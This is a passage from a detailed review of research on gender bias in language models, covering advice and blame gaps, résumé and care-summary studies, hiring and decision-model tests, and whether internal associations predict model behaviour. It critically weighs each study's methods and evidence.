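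In the intimate conflicts, the writer mistreats a partner, for example by listening to private recordings or diverting shared money. Both people's genders change between versions, so either a man wrongs his girlfriend or a woman wrongs her boyfriend. In the public conflicts, which involve colleagues or strangers, only the writer's gender changes.

Si and colleagues gave both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then rated every answer. These are the averages across the ten models.

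| Measure | Intimate, man writing | Intimate, woman writing | Public, man writing | Public, woman writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that put full blame on the writer | 82.8% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| Share of the answer that corrects or accuses | 67.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Share of the answer that empathises with the writer | 11.7% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

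In the intimate conflicts, all ten models blamed men more and empathised with women more, but the gap varied a good deal. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, from ByteDance, put full blame on 77% of the men and 39% of the women, while Kimi 2.5 did so for 96% of the men and 88% of the women.

In one of the public conflicts, a truck driver gets another driver to reverse by pretending that their own hands are shaking too much to steer. Kimi 2.5 praised a woman who did this for her "masterclass in de-escalation under pressure" but told a man that his manipulation was a problem. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration and ran each prompt only once, so the averages are much better evidence than this example.

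Gemini 3 Pro's ratings could be biased, because it could probably infer the writer's gender from the material it received or from phrases such as "your girlfriend". GPT-5.4's ratings pointed in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 might share the bias. A more reassuring check used three human annotators, who compared 200 pairs of answers without seeing the prompts or the writer's gender. Their majority judgement matched Gemini's direction 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure. This supports the direction of the finding more than its exact size.

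Post-training may widen the gap. In versions of a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the gap in full blame for intimate conflicts was 7.5 percentage points before post-training, 25.6 in a version trained to follow instructions and 38.4 in a version that reasons before it answers. However, the version without post-training rarely put full blame on anyone, which left less room for a gap.

### Harshness to men or protectiveness towards women

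A model might blame men more because it judges men more harshly, judges women more leniently, or judges anyone who wrongs a woman more harshly. In GAMA-Bench's intimate conflicts, all three would produce the same result, since the man's victim is always a woman and the woman's victim is always a man.

The public conflicts do not state the victim's gender, and the gap in full blame falls from 23 points to about 6. Protectiveness towards women may not explain the 17-point drop, because a dispute over a parking space or a work project also differs from a dispute with a partner in many other ways. Models can also assume a gender that a post does not state. For example, when a woman described confronting a stranger who was filming in a park, Doubao referred to the stranger as "he".

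GAMA-Bench also reports no results for writers of unstated gender. If models fully blamed 60% of such writers in the intimate conflicts, they would be harsh to men, while a figure of 83% would mean they were lenient to women. Running the same posts with all gendered words removed would help show which is the case.

In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a relationship forum on Reddit and rewrote each with all four combinations of the two people's genders. They then asked models whether each version described violence or abuse by a partner. The table gives the share of yes answers for three of the models.

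| Victim and perpetrator | Grok 3 | OpenAI's GPT | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, mistreated by a man | 19.7% | 16.2% | 31.1% |
| Man, mistreated by a man | 19.9% | 17.1% | 36.3% |
| Woman, mistreated by a woman | 16.1% | 14.8% | 40.1% |
| Man, mistreated by a woman | 16.4% | 12.2% | 30.6% |

The perpetrator's gender mattered most for Grok and GPT. Both found abuse more often when the perpetrator was a man, and his victim's gender made almost no difference. A bias towards protecting women would have led them to find abuse more often when the victim was a woman. Llama, by contrast, found the most abuse in same-sex couples. The table omits Gemini 3 because its published figures for the two same-sex pairings are identical on all ten questions, probably by mistake. Prama and colleagues had no expert assessment of which posts described abuse, so we can't tell from these results whether the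 models were too quick to accuse men or too slow to accuse women.

Other evidence does suggest that models are protective of women. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Nobody in the question has done anything wrong, so harshness toward male wrongdoers cannot explain a difference. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Seven of the ten models rated abuse, torture or both as more acceptable when the victim was a man, and the other three gave the same answer every time.

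Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7 for abusing a man, but it gave 7 for torture regardless of the victim's gender. That suggests a specific sensitivity to abuse of women rather than a general preference for protecting them. Claude Fable 5 showed only a small gap for abuse, 4.79 against 5.06, but it refused to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of the others. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) had found a similar pattern in GPT-4, so newer training had not removed it. These numbers are forced answers to an absurd dilemma, so they are a poor guide to the advice a model would give a couple.

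Both tendencies therefore exist, in different models and tasks. GAMA-Bench shows that men get harsher answers, but the intimate conflicts it uses as test cases can't show how much each tendency contributes to that harshness.

### From different words to harm

Some differences in description may reflect real experience. Mickel and colleagues cite research showing that women and other under-represented groups often face pressure to take on diversity work. A biography of a woman engineer who does such work may therefore be realistic, and one that mentioned no obstacles could leave out something true. Mickel and colleagues say that a single such biography is not necessarily a problem, but that the repeated pattern presents diversity as women's responsibility. Their study did not compare the generated biographies with ones by human writers, which would show whether models exaggerate this pattern.

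Real-world differences between women and men are a weaker explanation where researchers held the facts constant. Wan and colleagues' letters described women and men with the same careers. In GAMA-Bench, the gap in full blame between men and women was largest for invasions of privacy, at 26 points, and smallest for minor violence, at 19. Differences in physical danger might explain why models blamed men more for violence, but not why they judged listening to a partner's recordings more harshly when a man did it.

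Many of the words that distinguish descriptions of women are positive. Praise can still support a stereotype, as it does in benevolent sexism. Mickel and colleagues argue that stories of inspirational women make success seem to depend on individual effort and draw attention away from unfair institutions. But the opposite result would also look harmful. If men's biographies had mentioned more awards, a critic could say that the models downplayed women's achievements. To test for harm convincingly, researchers would have to state in advance which pattern counts as harmful and why.

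A statistically reliable difference can also be small. For agentic language in ChatGPT's letters, Wan and colleagues report a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 10.47, which chance would almost never produce. But with about 3,000 letters for each gender, that corresponds to a gap of only about 0.27 standard deviations, which is too small to detect from a single letter. In a random pair of one man's and one woman's letter, the man's would be more agentic about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

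Percentages can mislead in a similar way. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) compared models' verdicts on matching stories about a man and a woman. When GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts differed, it favoured the woman 85% of the time. But its verdicts differed on fewer pairs than any other tested model's. If they differed on 20 of 1,000 pairs (an invented figure), the 85% would be 17 pairs.

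A difference can affect readers who don't notice it. A man who asks about a quarrel sees only his own answer, so he can't know that a woman would have got a gentler one. But neither Mickel and colleagues nor Si and colleagues tested whether the descriptions or advice changed readers' beliefs, and Chien and Danks would want that evidence of harm.

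## How stereotypes enter decisions and services

People and software often make decisions about someone from a written description. A recruiter reads a résumé, or a care manager reads a summary of a client's file, and what the text emphasises can affect who gets the job or the care. A stereotyped description written by a language model can therefore lead to allocative harm, an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources. Models can also make such decisions themselves, and in many recent tests they favour women.

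### Résumés that a model writes and then scores

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested both steps with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They first had it write 34,560 résumés for applicants in 54 occupations, using 16 women's and 16 men's names of similar popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. They asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience in each résumé.

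The prompt gave only the applicant's name and the job, so the model had to make up the other details. On average, it made women 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 fewer years of experience. When the prompt gave no name and left the applicant's gender to the model, the men were still 1.3 years older.

American labour statistics show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the model's pattern does not reflect the workforce. The model may have learned it from text. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the more a role was associated with men, the more it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles.

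In the second step, the researchers gave each résumé back to the model with the job title and asked for a score from 1 to 100. Scores rose by about 0.04 points for each year of the applicant's age, after allowing for occupation and name. The rise was steeper for men, so older men scored highest. Among the youngest applicants, however, women outscored men. The Scimex press release, *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, says that the model rated older men above the female applicants but omits the result for the youngest.

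The first step contributed very little to the average score. At 0.04 points a year, being 1.6 years younger lowers a woman's score by about 0.06 points out of 100. The difference in slope has a larger effect, since a man's score would rise by about 1.2 points more than a woman's between the ages of 25 and 55. That could change the order of a shortlist if most applicants score in the 90s.

The second step also doesn't show that the model would score a man and a woman with identical résumés differently, because each résumé had its own text and those of older men may have described better careers. In real use, an applicant would correct an invented date of birth but might miss subtler inventions, such as the less agentic details that Wan and colleagues found in women's recommendation letters.

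### Care records that play down women's needs

Councils in England allocate social care for older people according to need, and staff may have to read decades of notes to judge that need. Language models can summarise these notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether the summaries differ by the person's gender, using social workers' written assessments of 617 older people in London.

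Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each assessment with the gender reversed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same needs. Rickman left out cases unsuited to the swap, such as those involving a mastectomy or domestic violence, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths: BART and T5, from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. The table shows how often their summaries used words about health.

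| Model | Physical health, women | Physical health, men | Mental health, women | Mental health, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |

Only Gemma showed statistically significant differences between its summaries of men and women. Its summaries of men had 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex", often to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

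When Gemma summarized one man's record, it mentioned a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck. When the same record had a woman's name, it wrote only that the text described her situation and healthcare needs. In another pair of summaries, it described the man as an 84-year-old living alone with poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences, mostly in which details they included. For example, BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. Although Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and the versions tested were similar in size, a council could not infer one model's behaviour from the other's result.

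Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the summaries, so Gemma's gap came mainly from leaving out women's conditions. The omission is clear because the record contains what the summary left out, and the man's summary shows that the model could have included it.

Two sentiment tools rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. A positive tone would help in a job reference, but in a service that prioritizes people with the greatest need, a woman who appears to be coping may get less care or wait longer for it.

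Rickman did not observe any decisions about care, so an effect on them is plausible but untested. Staff also meet the people they assess, so they may correct a misleading summary. The study used a small version of Gemma and assessments of at most 500 words, much shorter than a full file, so its result is weak evidence about the models a council might buy now.

### Hiring tests that favour women

In several recent tests, language models favoured women over men with equal records. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT assess entry-level candidates, and it rated women higher than similar men. At a certain cut-off score, the biases they found could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 2 percentage points for otherwise similar candidates. They concluded that the model could reduce gender bias in hiring but might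 not cure racial bias.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a stronger CV helped both genders equally. According to Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of more than 30,000 decisions, and every model favored women. Rozado said the source of the preference was unclear.

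The form of the question made a large difference. When the models rated each CV separately, women's scores were only slightly higher. A model choosing between two candidates must pick one, even if it rates them almost equally. Most models also tended to choose the candidate listed first, which would distort any test that did not vary the order.

Pairs of equal CVs show whether a model favours one gender, but they overstate how often this would affect who is hired. In most real hiring decisions, one candidate has better experience or qualifications, so a slight preference for women would not change the outcome.

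Some screening tools favour men. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of three models and nine occupations. Women's and men's names were selected at equal rates in only 37% of 27 tests, and men's names were selected more often in most of the rest. The models ranked résumés by how closely they matched a job description, which is a different task from the direct choice that Rozado tested.

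Rankings like these can also be unstable. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) reports that changing the gender or race in a résumé altered its ranking, but that unrelated changes could have effects of similar size. One candidate's drop in the ranking after a name change is therefore weak evidence of gender bias. An auditor would need to show that rankings usually shift in one direction, or that they shift more than they do after trivial edits.

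### Software that acts on the top answer

Some developers now sell models built specifically to make decisions. These "decision models" give a probability for each permitted answer, such as yes or no, and other software acts on the most probable one. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six of them: Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, and five open models from Perplexity, Cloudflare, IBM, Liquid AI and the developer Jared Palmer. The documentation Havinga checked contained no measurements of bias.

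The main test used 70 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, visas and organ transplants, in which "yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision had versions for a woman, a man and a non-binary person, at nine ages and in five racial groups. Havinga compared the log-odds of a favourable answer:

log-odds = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

In five of the six models, women's log-odds were between 0.05 and 0.10 higher than men's. In Liquid AI's d1, the difference was 0.018, which was not statistically significant. An increase of 0.10 in log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 52.5%, or from 90% to 90.9%. Non-binary people had a similar or larger advantage over men, reaching 0.21 in Perplexity's model.

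A shift this small changes the decision only when the model is close to undecided. If it raises a probability from 49% to 51.5%, "no" becomes "yes", but a person at 80% gets a "yes" either way. Depending on the model, swapping a man for a woman changed 34 to 110 of 3,150 top answers (about 1% to 3.5%). Most changes favoured women, although Perplexity's went both ways and d1's more often turned "yes" into "no". Some of Jev's changes were noise, since 1.4% of its top answers changed when Havinga repeated the same requests.

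Acting on a model's top answer can have a much larger effect when the question is about gender itself. Havinga also gave the models eight phrases in a child's misspelled English, including one about learning about volcanoes, and asked who wrote them. None was meant to hint at the child's gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" a mean probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named one or the other. Choosing the most likely word can similarly turn a slight preference for "he" into a story collection full of men.

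The loan and visa decisions did not show such a large jump because the facts of each case usually pushed the probability well away from 50%. The children's phrases gave the model almost no evidence, so a small lean decided most answers. Havinga wrote the phrases and did not test them on human raters, so some may contain unintended clues. When Havinga added "can't tell" to the options, clef-flash chose it for every phrase instead of guessing.

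Developers recommend acting only on confident answers. TypeSafe's example threshold would require a probability of at least 75% when there are two options, or about 67% when there are three. This threshold would catch nearly all the changed answers in the gender-swapped decisions. Across all six models, only one pair had different top answers that both passed. But if only the woman's answer passed, an application could still approve her immediately and send an otherwise identical man to a human reviewer.

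The threshold's effect was less reassuring on questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one question, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model must answer who the secretary was. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. The table shows what happened when models named a person anyway, across 570 such questions about gender.

| Model | Answers naming a person | Stereotyped share | Answers above threshold | Stereotyped share above threshold |
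|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's granite-switch | 347 | 76% | 212 | 85% |
| Cloudflare's clef-flash | 190 | 76% | 79 | 85% |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 124 | 72% | 30 | 67% |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider | 43 | 81% | 16 | 100% |

Jev never named a person, and none of the guesses by Palmer's Kev passed the threshold. In three of the other four models, the threshold removed many unsupported guesses, but a larger proportion of those left were stereotyped. The number of stereotyped answers from IBM's model fell from about 264 to 180. The threshold therefore reduced the harm overall, but the remaining errors were more one-sided and made with higher confidence.

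### How chatbots treat the person asking

Gender can also affect the help a chatbot gives its own user. OpenAI's 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues compared answers to the same request under different user names, using real conversations with the models of that time. In one example, an older model took "ECE" to mean early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's. But OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype.

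A user's writing style may also suggest a gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style had more features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct. The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models from Google, Meta and Mistral.

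Requests in the woman-associated style tended to produce less formal, easier-to-read text with shorter words. The effect was small and clearest in emails and job applications. In a repeat of the test with GPT-4, job applications averaged a reading level of about grade 13.3 for the woman-associated style and 13.7 for the direct one. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but length did not differ significantly in the repeat.

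The repeat also told the model to sign each document with a common woman's or man's name. The names made no significant difference, but the effect of style remained, so removing names from requests would not remove it. Because the effect depends on style, it would also apply to a man who wrote "maybe we could", but not to a woman who wrote a blunt instruction.

The rewritten requests may exaggerate what happens in practice. Raters scored each request's realism from 1 to 5, giving the woman-associated versions an average of 3.35 and the direct ones 4.33. One request for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter became a rambling message about bringing out "her passion for the water", adding a theme and a gender that the original did not mention. Models may therefore have been responding to odd wording or changed content as well as to a feminine style. The study also did not compare requests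 written by actual women and men.

Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not just mirroring the user's style, because the complexity of a request explained at most about a third of the variation in the replies. But mirroring could still have caused the average gap. The two sets of requests differed by 15 points on a formality scale and GPT-4's emails differed by about 3, so copying a fifth of the difference in style would have been enough.

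It is also unclear whether the simpler text was worse. In Dunham's article, Van Koevering says that an AI judge usually chose the reply to the direct request when asked which seemed more authoritative and competent. But when GPT-4 compared 105 pairs for competence in the paper, it judged 67 to be ties, chose the direct version in 25 and chose the woman-associated version in 11. No human colleagues or recruiters judged the replies, and some might prefer an easier-to-read cover letter.

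### How a model can stereotype women and still favour them

Havinga's results show that the same model can favour women in decisions and still stereotype them. IBM's granite-switch gave women slightly better odds of a loan or visa, but when it guessed who fitted a description in the BBQ questions, it usually followed the stereotype. A model can associate secretaries with women and also be more willing to approve a woman's application, because assuming what role she has is different from deciding whether she should get a loan or visa.

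The amount of information a model has also affects how much it relies on stereotypes. When the BBQ questions included the relevant evidence, all six models named the right person at least 90% of the time. Hiring tests with matched CVs likewise provide each candidate's qualifications, leaving the model less to guess. When GPT-4o mini wrote résumés from only a name and a job title, it had to guess nearly everything else, and it portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men.

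Some stereotypes may help women in decisions. Benevolent sexism treats women as deserving protection, and all six models in Havinga's study accepted harm to a man more readily than harm to a woman when it would prevent a disaster. The same bias could lead a model to favour a woman who needs a visa or a transplant. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that the moral preference causes the favourable decisions. Post-training meant to prevent discrimination against women could also lead models to favour them.

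Whether a description helps someone also depends on the decision it informs. "Independent" is praise in a job application, but in a care assessment it is a reason to offer less help. Gemma's positive summaries of women could therefore reduce the help they are offered.

A favourable bias at one stage can also hide an unfavourable one at another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a screening model adds one point for a woman's name and two points for each year of experience. If a chatbot drafts a woman's résumé with 0.9 fewer years than it would give a man, she loses 1.8 points, gains one for her name, and ends up 0.8 points behind him. An auditor who swapped the names on finished résumés would find only the one-point advantage.

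## Whether associations inside a model predict what it does

Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether associations inside a language model predict its behaviour, with mixed results. An embedding association score or a test of word probabilities may show that a model links "engineer" with men, but this does not establish that the model will mark down women who apply for engineering jobs.

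People disagree partly because they mean different things when they say that a model's associations predict what it does. They may mean that, of two models, the one with stronger gender associations will treat women worse, that a single model will treat women worst in the jobs it links most strongly with men, or that the associations cause the treatment, so removing them would help. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

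### Early tests with mostly negative results

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, examined software that used English and Spanish word embeddings to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech. The researchers compared each embedding's association score with two kinds of unfairness in the software, which were differences between groups in the share of true cases it found and in the share of its positive answers that were right.

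Embedding bias scores and unfairness in applications rose together only in very restricted settings. In many others, they had no correlation or a negative one, where embeddings with weaker stereotypes went with less fair applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to stop using embedding scores to measure bias in a model and to test the application instead.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, asked the same question about 19 newer models, which represent a word differently depending on its sentence. They suspected that poorly matched measures, noisy test data and differences in experimental set-up might be hiding a link. Even after they corrected for all three, the internal and task measures did not necessarily correlate.

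The choice of test words explains part of the failure. An earlier study found a strong correlation when it took both measures from the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but took the internal measure from a different dataset, and that measure then accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the task measure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, this time building the association scores from the words in each task's own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech.

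An association score seems to predict a model's behaviour best when the task is nearly a test of the association itself. Software that has to guess whether "she" is the physician or the secretary can rely directly on how strongly it associates each job with "she", but judging whether a post is hateful depends on many other things.

### Test questions and bedtime stories

Chatbot developers often report scores on short, artificial questions about stereotypes. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) called these "trick tests" and checked whether they predict what a model writes in more realistic use. They had three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short reading exercises for people learning English. The 40 jobs came from WinoBias,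 a standard set of pronoun puzzles. Half are held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

The researchers used three scores, each an average over the jobs:

neutrality = average of |share of men − share of women|

skew = average of (share of men − share of women)

stereotype = average of (share with the gender typical of the job − share with the other gender)

For the short tests, the researchers used the model's probabilities in place of shares, and calculated the stereotype score by comparing how well the model solved pronoun puzzles that did and didn't fit the stereotype. Here are the scores three imaginary models would get.

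| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of women and men in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only men in mostly male jobs, only women in mostly female jobs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only women in every job | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A model can score perfectly on one measure and get the worst possible score on another. A comparison between a short test and a realistic task is therefore fair only if it uses the same measure for both, as Lum and colleagues' comparison did.

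Of the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on all three short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, about as often as a model picked at random from the three would be. The pattern was similar for Flan-PaLM. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a company that tested bedtime stories would have learned little about bias in user profiles.

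Seven models are too few to rule out a modest link. The realistic tasks also tested only text, and nobody measured whether a story changed what a child believed. But anyone who wants to replace a realistic test with a short one has to show that the substitute works. In the published version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) say there may not yet be evidence to justify that substitution.

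### High correlations when both measures match

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Bias after Prompting*. They objected that earlier studies had used different measures for a model's internal associations and its behaviour. They used WinoBias sentences for both. For the internal measure, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two jobs in a sentence. For the behavioural measure, they gave the model the same sentence as a multiple-choice question.

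For each job, the bias was the percentage of the time the model chose it when the pronoun was "he", minus the percentage when the pronoun was "she". Across 40 jobs, the internal and behavioural figures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. In half of the sentences grammar allows either job, and in the other half only one can be right. The next table gives the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, for three of the models.

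| Model | Either job possible, internal | Either job possible, question | One right answer, internal | One right answer, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 48.7% | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4% | 17.1% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7% | 45.4% | 19.2% | 11.0% |

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias across jobs stays roughly the same, but the size of the bias can still change. Asking Llama 3 70B a question instead of reading off its probabilities cut the bias by more than half in ambiguous sentences, where either job was possible. In Llama 3 8B, the question format made little difference to the bias in ambiguous sentences but removed most of it from the others.

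In some models, the link also depended on the prompt. When the researchers began Llama 3 8B's prompt with a statement that reversed the stereotype for the two jobs, the correlation became negative. The average bias fell from about 28% to between 9% and 18%, depending on whether the statement used "most" or "all". In Falcon 40B, the correlation was still 0.87 with the "all" version. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the internal bias causes the behaviour. Both of their measures use the same puzzles, so a close match between them is much less surprising than a match between a puzzle and a hiring decision would be.

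Their result compares jobs within a model, while Cao, Lum and their colleagues compared models with each other, so it contradicts the negative results less directly than it seems to. Suppose model A leans towards men by 40 points for engineers and 20 for teachers on an internal test, and by 10 and 5 points in a task. Model B leans towards men by 20 and 10 points on the internal test, and by 30 and 15 in the task. In both models, the job with the stronger association has the larger bias in the task. But model B, which has the weaker associations, has a bias in the task three times as large as model A's. The internal test could help someone decide which jobs to check in a model they already have, but it would mislead someone choosing between the two models.

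### Unlearning a stereotype before a decision

Changing an association and then measuring the model's decisions tests the link between them more directly than a correlation does. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained the models on questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the other answer, and penalised any remaining difference between the two. It also penalised changes in the model's answers to neutral prompts.

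Without the penalty on the difference, the probability Gemma 2 assigned to the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to practically zero, which replaced one bias with its opposite.

The researchers then trained the models to predict from a person's description whether they earned more than $50,000, had a job, or were a good credit risk. The first column below shows the average difference in probability between the stereotyped answer and the other one. The remaining columns show the difference between women and men in the share who got a "yes".

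| Model | Stereotype gap | Income | Employment | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.42 → 0.03 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

Most of the gaps in decisions shrank. Across those gaps and two other measures of fairness, 23 of the 27 comparisons improved, and Arzaghi and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant overall. This is some of the best evidence that an association can contribute to unequal decisions.

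The results are also evidence that stereotypes inside a model can contribute little to its predictions. The training removed 85% to 93% of the stereotype gap, but only 2% to 3% of the gap in income predictions. Much of the gap in income predictions probably comes from the task's own data, in which more men than women have high incomes, and a model that learns to predict income will learn that too. The gaps in the credit results changed more, but in both directions, with Llama's more than doubling, and the credit dataset is small. Retraining also changes a model in other ways, so some of the improvement may not come from reducing the stereotype.

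### Measuring how expert a model takes someone to be

A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) searched the activations of three open models for a representation of the user's expertise. They suspected that a model might represent women's and men's expertise differently even if its answers looked the same.

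They began by writing two sets of sentences. In one, the speaker is an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years"), and in the other a beginner. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the expertise vector:

**e** = average activation for expert sentences − average activation for beginner sentences

To score a new prompt, they took the activation **h** at its last token and calculated how far it points in the direction of **e**. This is a scalar projection:

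expertise score = (**h** · **e**) ÷ length of **e**

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. If **e** is (3, 4), its length is 5. A prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. If changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt moved the activation to (1, 1), the score would fall to (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 1.4.

The first task used 2,000 questions that people in 20 professions might ask at work. A statement such as "For reference, I'm a woman" followed each question, and sometimes included the person's profession. As expected, scores were usually higher when the user's profession matched the question, and higher for adults than for children. Fuentes and Mueller also measured the reading level of each answer, since a model that treats the user as an expert should write more complex answers. They averaged two standard formulas based on sentence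 length and word difficulty.

To check that the vector affects the answers, they used a technique called steering, which adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is working:

new **h** = **h** + α**e**

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the user as an expert, and a negative α does the reverse. The reading level rose and fell accordingly.

Expertise scores differed between demographic groups, but reading levels hardly did. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gave higher scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian, though its answers differed little. Income, however, also affected reading levels. Mentioning the user's profession reduced the differences in two of the models but often increased them in Gemma 2 9B.

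The evidence on gender is weak. Fuentes and Mueller say the scores vary with gender, but their clearest examples concern race and income, and the differences between women and men depend on the profession and the model. Some of these differences contradict the stereotype that men are more competent. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, Black and Hispanic women had the highest scores and White men had considerably lower ones. The flat reading levels are less surprising, since Van Koevering and Field also found that a woman's or man's name made no significant difference to reading level.

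### What steering can and cannot show

Fuentes and Mueller also gave the models 111 résumés for a job in information technology and asked whether to hire each person. Each résumé appeared with names suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. Steering with the expertise vector changed the hiring rates, sometimes greatly.

| Model | Steered towards expertise | No steering | Steered away |
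|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Without steering, no model hired women and men at significantly different rates. The largest gap between women and men of the same race was 3.6 percentage points, or four résumés out of 111. Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences between groups in the expertise scores either. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, White women averaged 67.22 and White men 67.28. These results do not support their conclusion that the internal signals behind hiring differ between groups even though the decisions don't.

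Steering shows that a model's decisions can depend on the expertise vector, but not that the vector explains the decisions the model makes without steering. For example, steering Llama 3 8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half, yet without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller think the model relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

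The size of the change matters too. In the task with work questions, the researchers added or subtracted five to ten times the full difference between experts and beginners. Even if a change that large affects the answers, that doesn't show that the original difference does. The difference between "man" and "woman" may likewise be too small to change any answer.

To show convincingly that an association inside a model affects its decisions, researchers would need to find a gap in how the model treats women and men, find a matching gap in its activations, and show that removing only the internal gap shrinks the gap in treatment. They cannot do this when the decisions show no gap, as in this hiring test. Fuentes and Mueller point out that unusual prompts and further training can bring back behaviour that developers had trained away, and hidden biases might return in the same way. They did not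 test whether this happens with gender.

### Elite surnames and near-zero effects

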